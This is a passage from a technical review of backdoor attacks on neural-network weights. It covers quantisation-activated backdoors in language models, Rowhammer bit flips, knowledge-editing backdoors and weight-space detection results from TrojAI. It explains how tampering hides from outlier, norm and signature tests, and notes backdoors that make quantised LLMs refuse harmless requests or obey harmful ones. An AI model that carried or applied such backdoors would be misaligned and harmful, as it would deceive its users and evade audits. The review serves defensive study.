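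The attack worked much less well on Phi-2, which Evans and Tanner trained to answer questions about short passages. In the version that compressed only the final matrix, the backdoor already worked on 45.5% of triggered questions before compression. Compressing one matrix in every block of the network raised the rate from 14% to 99.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 87.5% to 55%, which a user would probably notice.

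Other kinds of compression can have the same effect. Evans and Tanner reproduced earlier attacks that rounding or pruning activates, and found that the amount of compression needed varied. The backdoor in a VGG16 classifier stayed dormant when they rounded the weights to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the attack succeeded on 90% of triggered images. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes a backdoor activated by pruning that keeps two of every four weights, and recommends testing models again after compression. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* likewise warns that the model users run can differ from the one certified at full precision.

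### When a small change leaves clean behaviour alone

The formulas above give the size of a change that produces chosen outputs, but an attacker also needs the model to keep working on inputs that weren't specified in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked when a small change can achieve both. In their argument, training has brought the clean loss to a minimum, where its slope is zero. A small change δ therefore raises the clean loss only through the curvature, by about ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The loss on triggered inputs has a nonzero slope g, so it changes by about g · δ. Halving δ therefore halves the attacker's benefit but cuts the increase in clean loss to a quarter.

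Balancing the two gives δ = −η H⁻¹g, where η is the ratio of triggered to clean training examples. Multiplying by H⁻¹ favours directions in which the clean loss is nearly flat. If the backdoor works once the triggered loss has fallen by an amount D, a sufficient change exists with an ℓ2 size of about

D / (‖g‖ cos θ)

where θ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. The change is small if g is large and points in a direction in which the clean loss is flat.

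Zhang and colleagues translate these conditions into a choice of trigger for logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. A strong trigger makes g large. The clean loss is flat along features that hardly vary in clean data, such as pixels in a blank corner or a word that people rarely use, so the attacker can change the weights on those features with almost no effect on clean inputs. The derivation starts by assuming that the change is small, and the translation extends to deep networks only by analogy.

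Work on data poisoning supports the condition on variance. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that for data following a bell curve, the best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction is enough.

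Strengthening the trigger in the training data can make a backdoor less effective. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the strength of the training trigger while keeping the trigger shown to the finished model constant. Attack success rose to a peak and then fell, because examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that the model barely adjusts its weights to fit them. They proved this for linear classifiers and saw the same pattern in an 18-layer network. Wang and colleagues found that stronger triggers always help, but they used the same trigger in training and testing. Both results concern models trained on poisoned data, so they apply to direct weight changes only to the extent that the attacker finds those changes by training.

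Training usually finds a small change that plants the backdoor, although the existence of such a change doesn't guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues explain why using two existing results about gradient descent. The time needed to reach a minimum grows exponentially with its distance from the starting point, so training reaches the nearby backdoored minimum first, and it then takes a very long time to leave.

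### Holding the logits in place

Clean accuracy can hide a good deal of change. A backdoored model that corrects 100 of the original's errors and makes 100 new ones has the same accuracy, but anyone who compares the two models' answers will see 200 differences. Zhang and colleagues designed logit anchoring to prevent such differences. For each clean input, it adds up the squared changes in the logits:

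L_anchor = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the original model's logit for class i and s′ᵢ is the altered model's. Training minimises a weighted average of this penalty and the ordinary backdoor loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for small changes, half the penalty is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original's.

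They tested anchoring with only 640 images or 64 texts available to the attacker. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Backdoor without anchoring | Backdoor with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 94.72% | 93.58% / 97.63% | 94.41% / 97.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 78.79% | 75.90% / 96.30% | 78.30% / 94.10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images) | 66.27% | 53.39% / 90.05% | 55.42% / 88.39% |
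| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.59% | 78.91% / 99.96% | 84.85% / 99.88% |
| SST-2 (sentences) | 92.32% | 87.61% / 99.77% | 88.53% / 99.66% |

Anchoring improved clean accuracy on all five datasets but lowered attack success by up to 2.2 points. The accuracy gains held up when the researchers repeated each experiment five times. Anchoring recovered nearly three-quarters of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about a sixth on Tiny-ImageNet, where the backdoored model remained almost 11 points less accurate than the original.

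The effect on individual answers was larger. On CIFAR-10, the average squared change in the logits fell from 1.387 to 0.356. The correlation between which images the original and backdoored models got right rose from 0.70 to 0.86.

Penalising the size of the weight change instead did not keep the logits close to the original model's. On CIFAR-10 it produced the smallest weight change, with an ℓ2 size of 0.88 compared with 1.33 for anchoring, but the logits still moved by 1.158. When the attacker had the full training set, anchoring slightly enlarged the weight change, from 2.11 to 2.23, but cut the movement of the logits from 0.998 to 0.371. A model's outputs can therefore stay closer to the original's even when its weights move further away.

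## How does this differ from other ways of tampering with parameters?

Garg and colleagues plant a backdoor by changing nearly every weight slightly. Other attackers overwrite a narrow part of the network, flip a single bit in a computer's memory, or exploit the rounding users apply to compress a model. These methods require different kinds of access and leave different evidence.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a dilemma for the attacker. Small changes to many weights may disappear if the user adds random noise to the model or fine-tunes it (trains it further). Large changes to a few weights are more durable but may stand out from the other weights. Hong and colleagues designed their attack to avoid both problems.

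### Building a path by hand

An attacker can silence many of a trained network's neurons (the individual outputs of its layers) without lowering its accuracy. Hong and colleagues look for such neurons that also respond differently when the trigger is present. They then strengthen the connections between these neurons to form a path from the trigger to the logit of the attacker's class. In fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output, the path uses 3% to 10% of the neurons.

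The attacker needs the model's weights and 50 to 250 sample inputs, but not the training data. On a laptop, planting the backdoor took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for the largest. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered inputs and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about three points at most.

The altered weights stay within the range of values already present in their layer. To test whether this hid them, Hong and colleagues chose the model with the largest share of altered weights, a classifier of street numbers. They plotted its weights layer by layer, next to those of a clean model and of one backdoored by poisoned training data. The weights of all three models closely followed the same bell curve, and the researchers concluded that a defender would struggle to tell the models apart even with a clean one for comparison.

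That conclusion applies to distributions, which show how many weights have each value but not where those weights are. A defender with a reference model would find that the weights differ only along the path. Without one, the defender could still compare each neuron's weights with its neighbours' weights, which a plot of the whole layer doesn't do.

### Replacing a strip of the network

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues first train a very narrow network to give a large output when the input contains the trigger and almost none otherwise. They then write this network over a strip of the victim's network and connect its output to the attacker's target class.

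In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, a strip one channel wide took up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every triggered image and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it succeeded more than 99% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%.

To insert the strip, the attacker has to know the model's architecture and be able to write to its file, but does not need to know its weights. The same strip works in any model with that architecture, whereas Garg and colleagues' attacker has to train each victim model separately. Qi and colleagues therefore warn that a computer virus could carry the strip from one machine to another.

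The attacker sets the weights that link the strip to the rest of the network to exactly zero so that the two don't interfere. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a strip one neuron wide uses one weight and needs 1,022 others set to zero, all in the same row and column as that weight. Training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, so the zeros should be easy to find unless someone has also pruned the model. An attacker who reuses a strip also leaves the same weights in every model they attack, which a scanner could search for.

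### Flipping bits in memory

To run a model, a computer copies its weights from a file into memory, and a bit-flip attack changes only that copy. The usual method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and flip from one to zero or the reverse. The attacker must know the model's weights and have a program running on the same machine.

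Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced backdoors of this kind in *TBT*. They flipped 84 bits, out of 88 million, in the weights of an 18-layer image classifier. All 84 were in the last layer, and the altered model put 92% of triggered test images in the attacker's class. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed to flip only one bit in models with 32-bit weights. Across four image datasets, their attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered inputs on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a similar attack with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

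A single flip can do this only if it moves the weight a long way. In an 8-bit model, each weight is a whole number of steps, and the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps from zero. Flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step, while flipping the highest moves it by 128, slightly more than the layer's largest weight. The result must still fit in 8 bits, so it is never more than one step outside the layer's usual range. A 32-bit weight isn't limited in this way, and flipping one bit in its exponent, the part that sets its scale, can turn 0.75 into 1.5.

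Li and colleagues rule out flipping the bits that hold a 32-bit weight's finer digits because this changes the weight too little. They also rule out flipping the highest exponent bit because this makes the whole model malfunction. They then design the trigger to suit the altered weight, whereas Garg and colleagues choose the trigger first and fit the weights to it.

These attacks are harder on real memory chips than the number of flips suggests. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to carry one out on hardware, and they spread the changes across the layers instead of concentrating them in the last one. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, note that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that their locations differ from chip to chip, and that hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose. They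 argue that earlier success rates typically reflect one favourable result on one device.

Roy and colleagues instead plan the backdoor around all the flips that a particular chip produces. On three chips, their attack success rate was close to 90% and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the approach to computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory, with an average attack success rate of 88.9% and clean accuracy of 86.3%. This version also requires the attacker to pause the victim's program twice while the program loads the model. These results are well short of the near-perfect ones for a single chosen flip but are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do in practice.

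The newest targets include models that control robots. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, used 68 flips, which alter at most 61 parameters, to make two such models fail when a chosen object is in view. Attack success ranged from 90.22% to 100%. In scenes without added objects, the attack reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points. In one set of tests where the trigger was a red mug, an orange mug in one orientation also caused failures, cutting the share of completed tasks to 64.85%.

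Roy and colleagues write that attacks on weights in memory leave no forensic trace. The model file is unchanged, so inspecting it or checking its hash would not reveal the attack, and reloading it from disk restores the clean weights. An outlier test on the file would miss even an enormous change to a weight, but a defender could still find the change by checking the weights in memory while the model runs.

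### Editing what a language model knows

Researchers developed knowledge editing to correct individual facts in a language model, such as the name of a country's president, without retraining it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make the model associate a trigger with the attacker's chosen output. The attack needs only 15 samples and adjusts a subset of the parameters. It succeeds on up to 100% of triggered inputs, preserves performance on ordinary ones, and survives later fine-tuning.

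An edit of this kind can change only a few of a model's matrices but most of the weights in each. By Evans and Tanner's formula, the smallest change that gives a layer new outputs for 15 inputs without affecting its other outputs has a rank of at most 15. Such a change can still alter every weight in the matrix, and Liu and colleagues' rank-1 edits altered nearly all of them. A defender would therefore do better to examine the matrix's singular values than its individual weights.

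### Behaviour that appears after rounding

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights to a small set of values. In the simple scheme that Rakin and colleagues use, the values are evenly spaced. For weights stored in N bits, the step between them is

Δ = largest weight in the layer / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. Take the earlier example of an output with 10,000 features, and suppose that its largest weight is 0.04. With 4 bits, the step is 0.04 / 7 = 0.0057, and every weight between 0.0086 and 0.0143 becomes 0.0114.

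Quantisation maps all values within an interval to the same value, so a weight can move anywhere within its interval without affecting the quantised model. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, the attacker first trains a model to misbehave both before and after quantisation. The attacker then trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping every weight within its interval. The published model behaves well, but quantising it brings the misbehaviour back.

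The larger the rounding step, the more the attacker can hide. On average, a weight can move half a step in a chosen direction before it rounds to a different value. Across 10,000 features, such moves can shift a logit by about 29 with 4-bit rounding but by only 1.6 with 8-bit rounding. This is consistent with Evans and Tanner's test of a VGG16 classifier, in which a backdoor stayed dormant at 8 bits and became active at 4.

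Researchers have shown that several common formats are vulnerable. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) covers one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to GGUF, a family of formats widely used to run language models on personal computers. Some GGUF formats choose the rounded values by optimisation, so the attacker estimates the intervals from the differences between the original and rounded weights.

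The attacker must fine-tune and publish a model, and know roughly how users will compress it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* adds that the misbehaviour should look like an ordinary limitation of the model rather than an obvious error. Some attackers tamper with the quantisation process instead, according to a short survey in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026). The published weights can then be clean.

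*ReQOR* (2026) lists three effects that quantisation can activate: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful ones. The full-precision model still behaves properly, so the defender can use it as a reference for repairing the quantised one. The defender has no such reference when a dense backdoor works at full precision.

### Would rounding hide a dense change or erase it?

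Garg and colleagues suggest that rounding could conceal the attack. Their example is a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which changes by about 33% on an 8-bit device, but a weight that small has almost no effect on the output, however large the percentage error. It is more useful to compare the perturbation budget ε with the error that rounding can cause.

Rounding weights to 16 bits moves them too little to explain the backdoor's changes. In the standard 16-bit format, rounding moves a weight of 0.05 by at most 0.000015, while a backdoor limited to changes of 0.005 per weight can move it more than 300 times as far. Rounding to 8 bits is a more plausible explanation. The largest weight in the 20-layer image classifier tested was about 2.2, so a single 8-bit scale for the whole network would have a step of 0.017 and could move a weight by up to 0.0086. That is enough to explain changes of 0.005 but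 not 0.01. Many quantisers use a separate scale for each layer, which makes the steps smaller in layers whose largest weight is smaller.

Rounding would hide the change only from a defender who could not repeat it. A defender with a reference model can round it in the same way and compare the results, which should match exactly if the weights were not otherwise changed. Rounding also cannot account for changes in a full-precision model whose weights lie between grid points, because rounded weights all lie on a regular grid.

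It might seem that rounding would erase any change much smaller than a step. In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker raises a logit by 5 by moving every weight by 0.0005, less than a tenth of the 4-bit step. Most weights round to the same value as before. But about 8.75% of them were close enough to the edge of their interval to cross it, and each of those moves by a full step in the attacker's direction. The logit rises by

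875 × 0.0057 ≈ 5

This typically varies by about 0.16 by chance. The rounded model therefore keeps almost all of the effect, although only 875 of its weights differ from those of a clean model rounded the same way.

Three conditions could make rounding erase the backdoor:

- The weights were already on the grid. If someone has quantised the model before the attack, a change smaller than half a step moves no weight across an edge, and rounding the model again restores every weight.
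- The attacker has kept each weight within its interval, as in the repair stage of a quantisation attack.
- Only a few weights carry the backdoor. If ten weights each move by a twentieth of a step, there is a 60% chance that none of them crosses an edge.

Very coarse rounding also weakens the backdoor. With 2 bits, the step is as large as the largest weight, so most weights become zero. The logit then rises by only about 2.2.

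The same reasoning casts doubt on Hong and colleagues' claim that random noise easily removes the dense changes made by Garg and colleagues' attack. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005, as large as the attacker's own changes, would typically shift the logit by only 0.05. Hong and colleagues report noise tests only for handcrafted backdoors, which still succeeded at least 98% of the time when the noise had reduced the model's accuracy by 5%.

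These calculations cover one layer, and errors can build up across many. Garg and colleagues did not test rounded versions of their attacked models. The closest evidence comes from Evans and Tanner's control models, which had ordinary backdoors. In the image classifiers, those backdoors still worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs after low-rank compression. But the training had also rewarded the backdoor in the compressed versions, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive if the attacker hadn't planned for compression.

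### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a finished model is to fine-tune it on data that includes triggered examples. This also changes most of the weights, but without a limit on how much each one can change. The table shows how removing the limit affects one of Garg and colleagues' movie-review classifiers, which started with a clean accuracy of 80.78%.

| | Limit of 0.01 | No limit |
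|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.60% | 80.36% |
| Attack success rate | 99.15% | 100% |
| Largest move, relative to the largest weight | 0.33% | 5.24% |
| ℓ2 size of the change, relative to the weights | 2.34% | 3.99% |

As in the image classifiers, the limit evens out the weight changes more than it reduces their overall size, mainly by removing the few large changes that an outlier test on individual weights would be most likely to flag. The limit also lowers clean accuracy by nearly three points, so an attacker who doesn't expect anyone to inspect the weights has little reason to use it.

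Honest fine-tuning also changes most of the weights, with no limit on the size of the changes. A dense weight difference is therefore very weak evidence of tampering in a model that its publisher describes as fine-tuned, but clear evidence in a model that is supposed to be an exact copy.

### Where the categories overlap

Rounding can make a dense change sparser. In the 4-bit example, it turned 10,000 small changes into 875 larger ones. Whether an attack counts as dense can therefore depend on whether the defender examines the weights before or after rounding. It can also depend on how much of the model the defender examines, because an edit may change every weight in one matrix and none elsewhere.

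An attacker can also combine sparse and dense changes, as in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, where dense noise masks a sparse signal. A count of altered weights would classify the result as dense, although the noise only hides the backdoor. Mendoza-Smith produced a sparse edit using projected optimisation, the basis of Garg and colleagues' dense attack.

An attacker does not always have to alter the model's own weights. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that needs only a disguised adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust. Checking the trusted model alone would not reveal the attack.

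The table compares the typical form of each attack.

| Attack | How many weights move | How far | Where | What the attacker needs | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense change with a limit | Most | At most ε each | Whole network | Weights, training data or a substitute, and training time | Small differences from a reference model almost everywhere |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | Most | No limit | Usually the whole network | Weights, poisoned data and training time | Dense differences with some long moves, much like honest fine-tuning |
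| Handcrafted path | Those along a path through some of the neurons | Far, but within the layer's usual range | A path through several layers | Weights and 50 to 250 samples | Normal distributions in each layer, but large differences from a reference model along the path |
| Subnetwork replacement | Those in and around a narrow strip | Overwritten or set to zero | One strip through the network | Architecture, a few samples and write access | Rows and columns of exact zeros |
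| Bit flips | One to several dozen | Often very far | Last layer, or chosen points in several layers | Weights and a program on the same machine | None in the file, only in memory |
| Knowledge editing | A subset | No fixed limit | Selected parts of a language model | Weights and about 15 samples | Differences confined to the edited parts, probably of low rank |
| Quantisation-activated behaviour | Most | No limit at first, then within rounding intervals | Most of the network | Weights, training time and knowledge of the rounding method | Different behaviour before and after rounding |

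## Can outlier analysis find the change in the suspect's weights alone?

In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker raised one logit by 5 by moving every weight in a row by 0.0005. A defender with no original to compare it with has only the altered row. Its weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, so none of the moves stands out. Combining the weights into a single number hardly helps. The row's ℓ2 size, or norm, was about 1 before the attack. The change has a norm of 0.05 and points in a nearly unrelated direction, so the new norm is

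√(1² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.00125

Chance alone makes the norms of clean rows like this one vary by about 0.007, so the attack raises the row's z-score by less than 0.2.

Norms are not much more useful in real models. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI programme have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a test based on them did no better than guessing. A classifier that used each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms carry some information, but not enough to rely on.

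### The singular values of a layer

An attacker who alters all 1,000 rows of the example's layer leaves a stronger clue, because every row then contains the same pattern or its negative. The change has one nonzero singular value, 1.58. If the original weights are random, the layer's largest singular value is about 1.32 before the attack and about 1.91 after it. A defender could notice a value that large without having the original weights.

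A rank-1 change to a matrix of N random weights noticeably shifts the largest singular value only if the change's ℓ2 size exceeds about 1/N^¼ of the matrix's. For the example's 10 million weights, this threshold is 1.8%, and the 5% change exceeds it. The rank-1 edit that Liu and colleagues' language model made to a matrix of 22.54 million weights was 0.54% of the matrix's ℓ2 size, well below the threshold of 1.45%.

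Real layers are also harder to judge than random ones because training creates strong patterns of its own. A defender who finds a large singular value can't tell from its size whether it comes from a backdoor or from something useful.

### A mark on the target class

Some backdoors leave a more specific trace. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for it in the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each class. If z is the list of features that reaches this layer, one training step changes the row for class i as follows:

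wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the model's probability for class i. The bracket is positive only for examples with label i, so each row gains multiples of its own class's features and loses multiples of other classes' features.

An attacker who poisons the training data takes examples from every class, adds the trigger and labels them all as the target class. A stop sign with a yellow square on it still has most of the features of a stop sign, so training increases the target row's weights on features from every class. Because the features in many image classifiers come out of a ReLU function and are never negative, these increases raise the row's average weight.

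To find a row whose average is too high, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, which looks for one outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

The ten class statistics used earlier to illustrate outlier tests ran from 8 to 12, with one value of 20, so Q is (20 − 12) / (20 − 8) = 0.67. In a model with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, and the cut-off is lower for models with more classes. The test needs no data and almost no computing time, and it identifies the suspected target class.

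Fields and colleagues applied the test to 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. Some of the triggers were small coloured polygons. With a cut-off of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones, which gives a distinguishing advantage of about 94 percentage points.

The other triggers were Instagram-style filters that alter the whole image. For these, the paper gives two different miss rates at a false alarm rate of 9%, 2% in the text and 16.3% in a table. The table is more believable, because it also shows the test missing 4.7% of these backdoored models even when it flagged 44.6% of the clean ones.

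The mark also appeared after TrojanNN, an attack that retrains part of a finished model. In face-recognition and speech models, the target class clearly had the highest average weight. The test failed on an age classifier because the target class's average had been unusually low before the attack raised it.

Fields and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test by penalising a high average in the target row during training. This removed the outlier, but on a traffic-sign task clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%. Many of the target row's weights also bunched around one small negative value, which was easy to see in a plot.

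### Would a small dense change leave the mark?

Fields and colleagues did not test attacks that cap the change to each weight. A cap of ε also limits the rise in any row's average to ε, but this limit alone doesn't hide the mark the attack leaves.

In the running example, the features are +1 or −1, so the attacker raises about half of the weights and lowers the others, which barely changes the row's average. ReLU features would make the same attack easier to detect. Suppose half of the 10,000 features are 1 on the triggered input and the others are 0. The smallest change that raises the logit by 5 adds 0.001 to each of the 5,000 active weights, which raises the row's average by 0.0005. The averages of random rows vary by only 0.0001, so this row would stand out. In a trained model, though, the averages of clean rows may vary much more, as the age classifier shows.

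An attacker who changes the whole network, as Garg and colleagues did, can also train the earlier layers to give triggered inputs the features of the target class, so that the last layer hardly needs to change. Fields and colleagues' speech models provide slight evidence of this. TrojanNN retrains only the layers after the neurons it targets. When those neurons were earlier in the network, so that more layers changed, the target row's average rose only about half as much.

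### Code models and vision transformers

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same mark in models built from nine pre-trained language models for source code. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was vulnerable or whether two pieces of code were clones. The trigger was either a line of code that had no effect or a renamed variable. On the clone task, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in all nine models, but none showed a shift in the target class's weights.

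The researchers then froze the pre-trained weights so that only the classifier layer could change. They saw no major shift in the weights, even in models where the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. They suggest that this is because a large model spreads the backdoor over more weights and because subtle triggers need only small changes. The results from the frozen models weaken the first explanation, because all of the change had to be in the classifier layer.

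The method might also fail here for two simpler reasons. Fields and colleagues' argument depends on features never being negative, which isn't generally true of the features that reach a language model's last layer. Dixon's test is also useless with two classes, because Q is the gap between neighboring averages divided by the whole range, and with only two averages that is always 1. Hussain and colleagues compared plots of the two rows instead, which could miss a small shift.

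Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tried a different test on transformer image models. Every layer in a transformer adds its output to a shared list of numbers, and the final classifier reads each class's score from that list. An early layer can therefore add output directly in the direction that the classifier associates with one class. This would be strange for an ordinary image, because early layers have barely begun to analyse it, but it could work well for a backdoor.

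The test measures how strongly each class's row in the classifier lines up with the output weights of the first few layers, and keeps only alignments above a threshold. It then compares the two highest-scoring classes:

Z = (highest score − second highest) / spread of the other classes' scores

The test flags the model if Z is above 3. It takes about a minute and needs no images. It easily found backdoors from WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, and from BPP, whose trigger is a subtle reduction in colour depth. Results were borderline for SSBA, a third subtle trigger, and the test did not work at all for visible patches such as TrojanNN's.

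Fields and colleagues' test worked best on patches, so the two tests have nearly opposite weaknesses. A defender could run both, but each checks for only one mechanism by which a backdoor might work, not for tampering in general. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker who controls the training could bypass their test fairly easily.

### Learning what clean weights look like

Another approach is to study many clean models and flag a suspect that differs from them. Researchers usually measure how well this works by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

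Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, fine-tuned the face-recognition network FaceNet 30 times on clean data. They also made 22 versions with a backdoor that let one person pass as another. They examined a layer of 917,504 weights, arranged as 1,792 lists of 512, and built a detector from 18 of the clean networks:

1. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the lists vary most. Keeping 76 of these directions preserved 95% of the variation.
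2. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of many bell curves, describes where the shortened lists of a clean network usually lie.
3. The detector calculates how probable a suspect's lists are under that description and flags the suspect if the probability is too low.

The AUC was 1.0 on the other 12 clean networks and the 22 backdoored ones. The best description was a mixture of 1,792 bell curves, one for each list. All the networks had started from the same pre-trained weights, so each list had nearly the same values in every network. The mixture therefore works much like a reference model with a margin of error around each neuron. A defender needs the clean training data and enough computing power to train the network many times to build it, and someone who has just downloaded a finished model usually has neither.

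In principle, this kind of detector suits dense changes because it adds up evidence from every weight. Suppose that clean training runs differ independently in each weight, with a known standard deviation. Moving all 917,504 weights by 7% of that standard deviation would then raise the sum of squared deviations by more than three of the sum's own standard deviations. But real training runs vary in correlated ways, and 18 networks are too few to measure the variation precisely. Principal component analysis also discards the directions in which clean weights vary least, where a small change would be easiest to detect. Unnervik and Marcel did not cap the size of their attacker's changes, so their result doesn't show how small a change the method could find.

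### Learning from backdoored models too

If the defender also has examples of backdoored models, a classifier can learn to tell them from clean ones. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, trained 450 small networks to read handwritten digits, half of them with a backdoor. They compressed each network's weights, used a matrix factorisation method to extract a few patterns, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 400 of the networks. The method reached an AUC of 0.91 on the other 50 networks and 0.89 on object detectors from TrojAI.

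The digit test was rather easy because every backdoor used the same white patch and made the network classify a 0 as a 9. A classifier could do well by learning the traces of that one kind of backdoor.

Huster and colleagues used a simpler method, logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by its own fixed number and adds up the results. Each model had far more weights than there were models to learn from, so they first kept only the 1,000 weights that individually best separated clean from backdoored models.

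This approach assumes that a weight in a given position has the same function in every model, which isn't true of models that start training from different random weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights in the file but not what the network computes, and training is as likely to produce one order as another.

Huster and colleagues' solution was to sort the weights within each layer from smallest to largest. The first clue is then always the layer's smallest weight, whichever neuron it belongs to. Sorting discards the information about which weights are connected, but it made a great difference for models trained from random weights. Reese and colleagues give these results in TrojAI's final report:

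| Models trained from random weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5-layer network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

A layer's sorted weights describe their distribution in great detail. The classifier, trained on hundreds of labelled models, can detect differences too small to see in plots like those of Hong and colleagues.

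### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors in rounds, each with its own set of clean and backdoored models. The table gives AUCs for a version of the linear classifier that does not subtract a reference model or sort the weights. The next column covers a second team's classifier, which uses summary statistics such as each layer's mean, extremes, norms and singular values. The last column gives the best other result that Reese and colleagues list alongside the linear classifier's.

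| Models (round) | Linear classifier | Summary statistics | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors (10) | 0.90 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers (11) | 0.97 | – | 0.96 |
| Object detectors (13) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing and control agents (14) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models (15) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing and control agents (16) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

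Sorting changed the linear classifier's results in these rounds by 0.02 at most. The summary statistics also worked well on two collections of malware detectors, with an AUC of 0.99 on each, but reached only 0.72 on a third. Screening all the models with these statistics took less than an hour in most rounds.

The high scores for image and language models depend partly on how TrojAI made the models, most of which started from a common pre-trained model. Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the same reference from every model doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate them. A classifier with enough labelled examples can therefore learn the common starting point without being given it. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, because a single source model made detection much easier.

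It is unclear what these classifiers detect. A linear classifier can recognise a new backdoor only if the backdoor moves some of the same weights in the same direction as earlier backdoors did. In the running example, two attackers with unrelated triggers make almost entirely different changes. Yet in a test on small networks that recognise clothing, sorting the weights gave AUCs of up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different kind of trigger from the training models. Poisoned training must have left some common side effect in the distribution of weights. An attacker who makes a small capped change to a finished model may not produce the same side effect. TrojAI's results don't show whether that happens, because the programme generally planted its backdoors by training on poisoned data.

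Reese and colleagues also report that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to larger models needing less change to each weight, which is expected when a backdoor is spread over more weights. They advise caution about this explanation because larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more training examples. Spare capacity may also matter, because a large network with an easy task has many weights it doesn't need, and a backdoor can be hidden among them.

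Memory use is another obstacle. A third TrojAI team designed classifiers whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. On small networks that recognise malicious PDF files, a version that used the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights often needed more memory than the 24 gigabytes on the team's graphics processor, and single layers of language models can be much larger.

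Overall, the programme judges that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has reference sets, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

### An audit by a language-model agent

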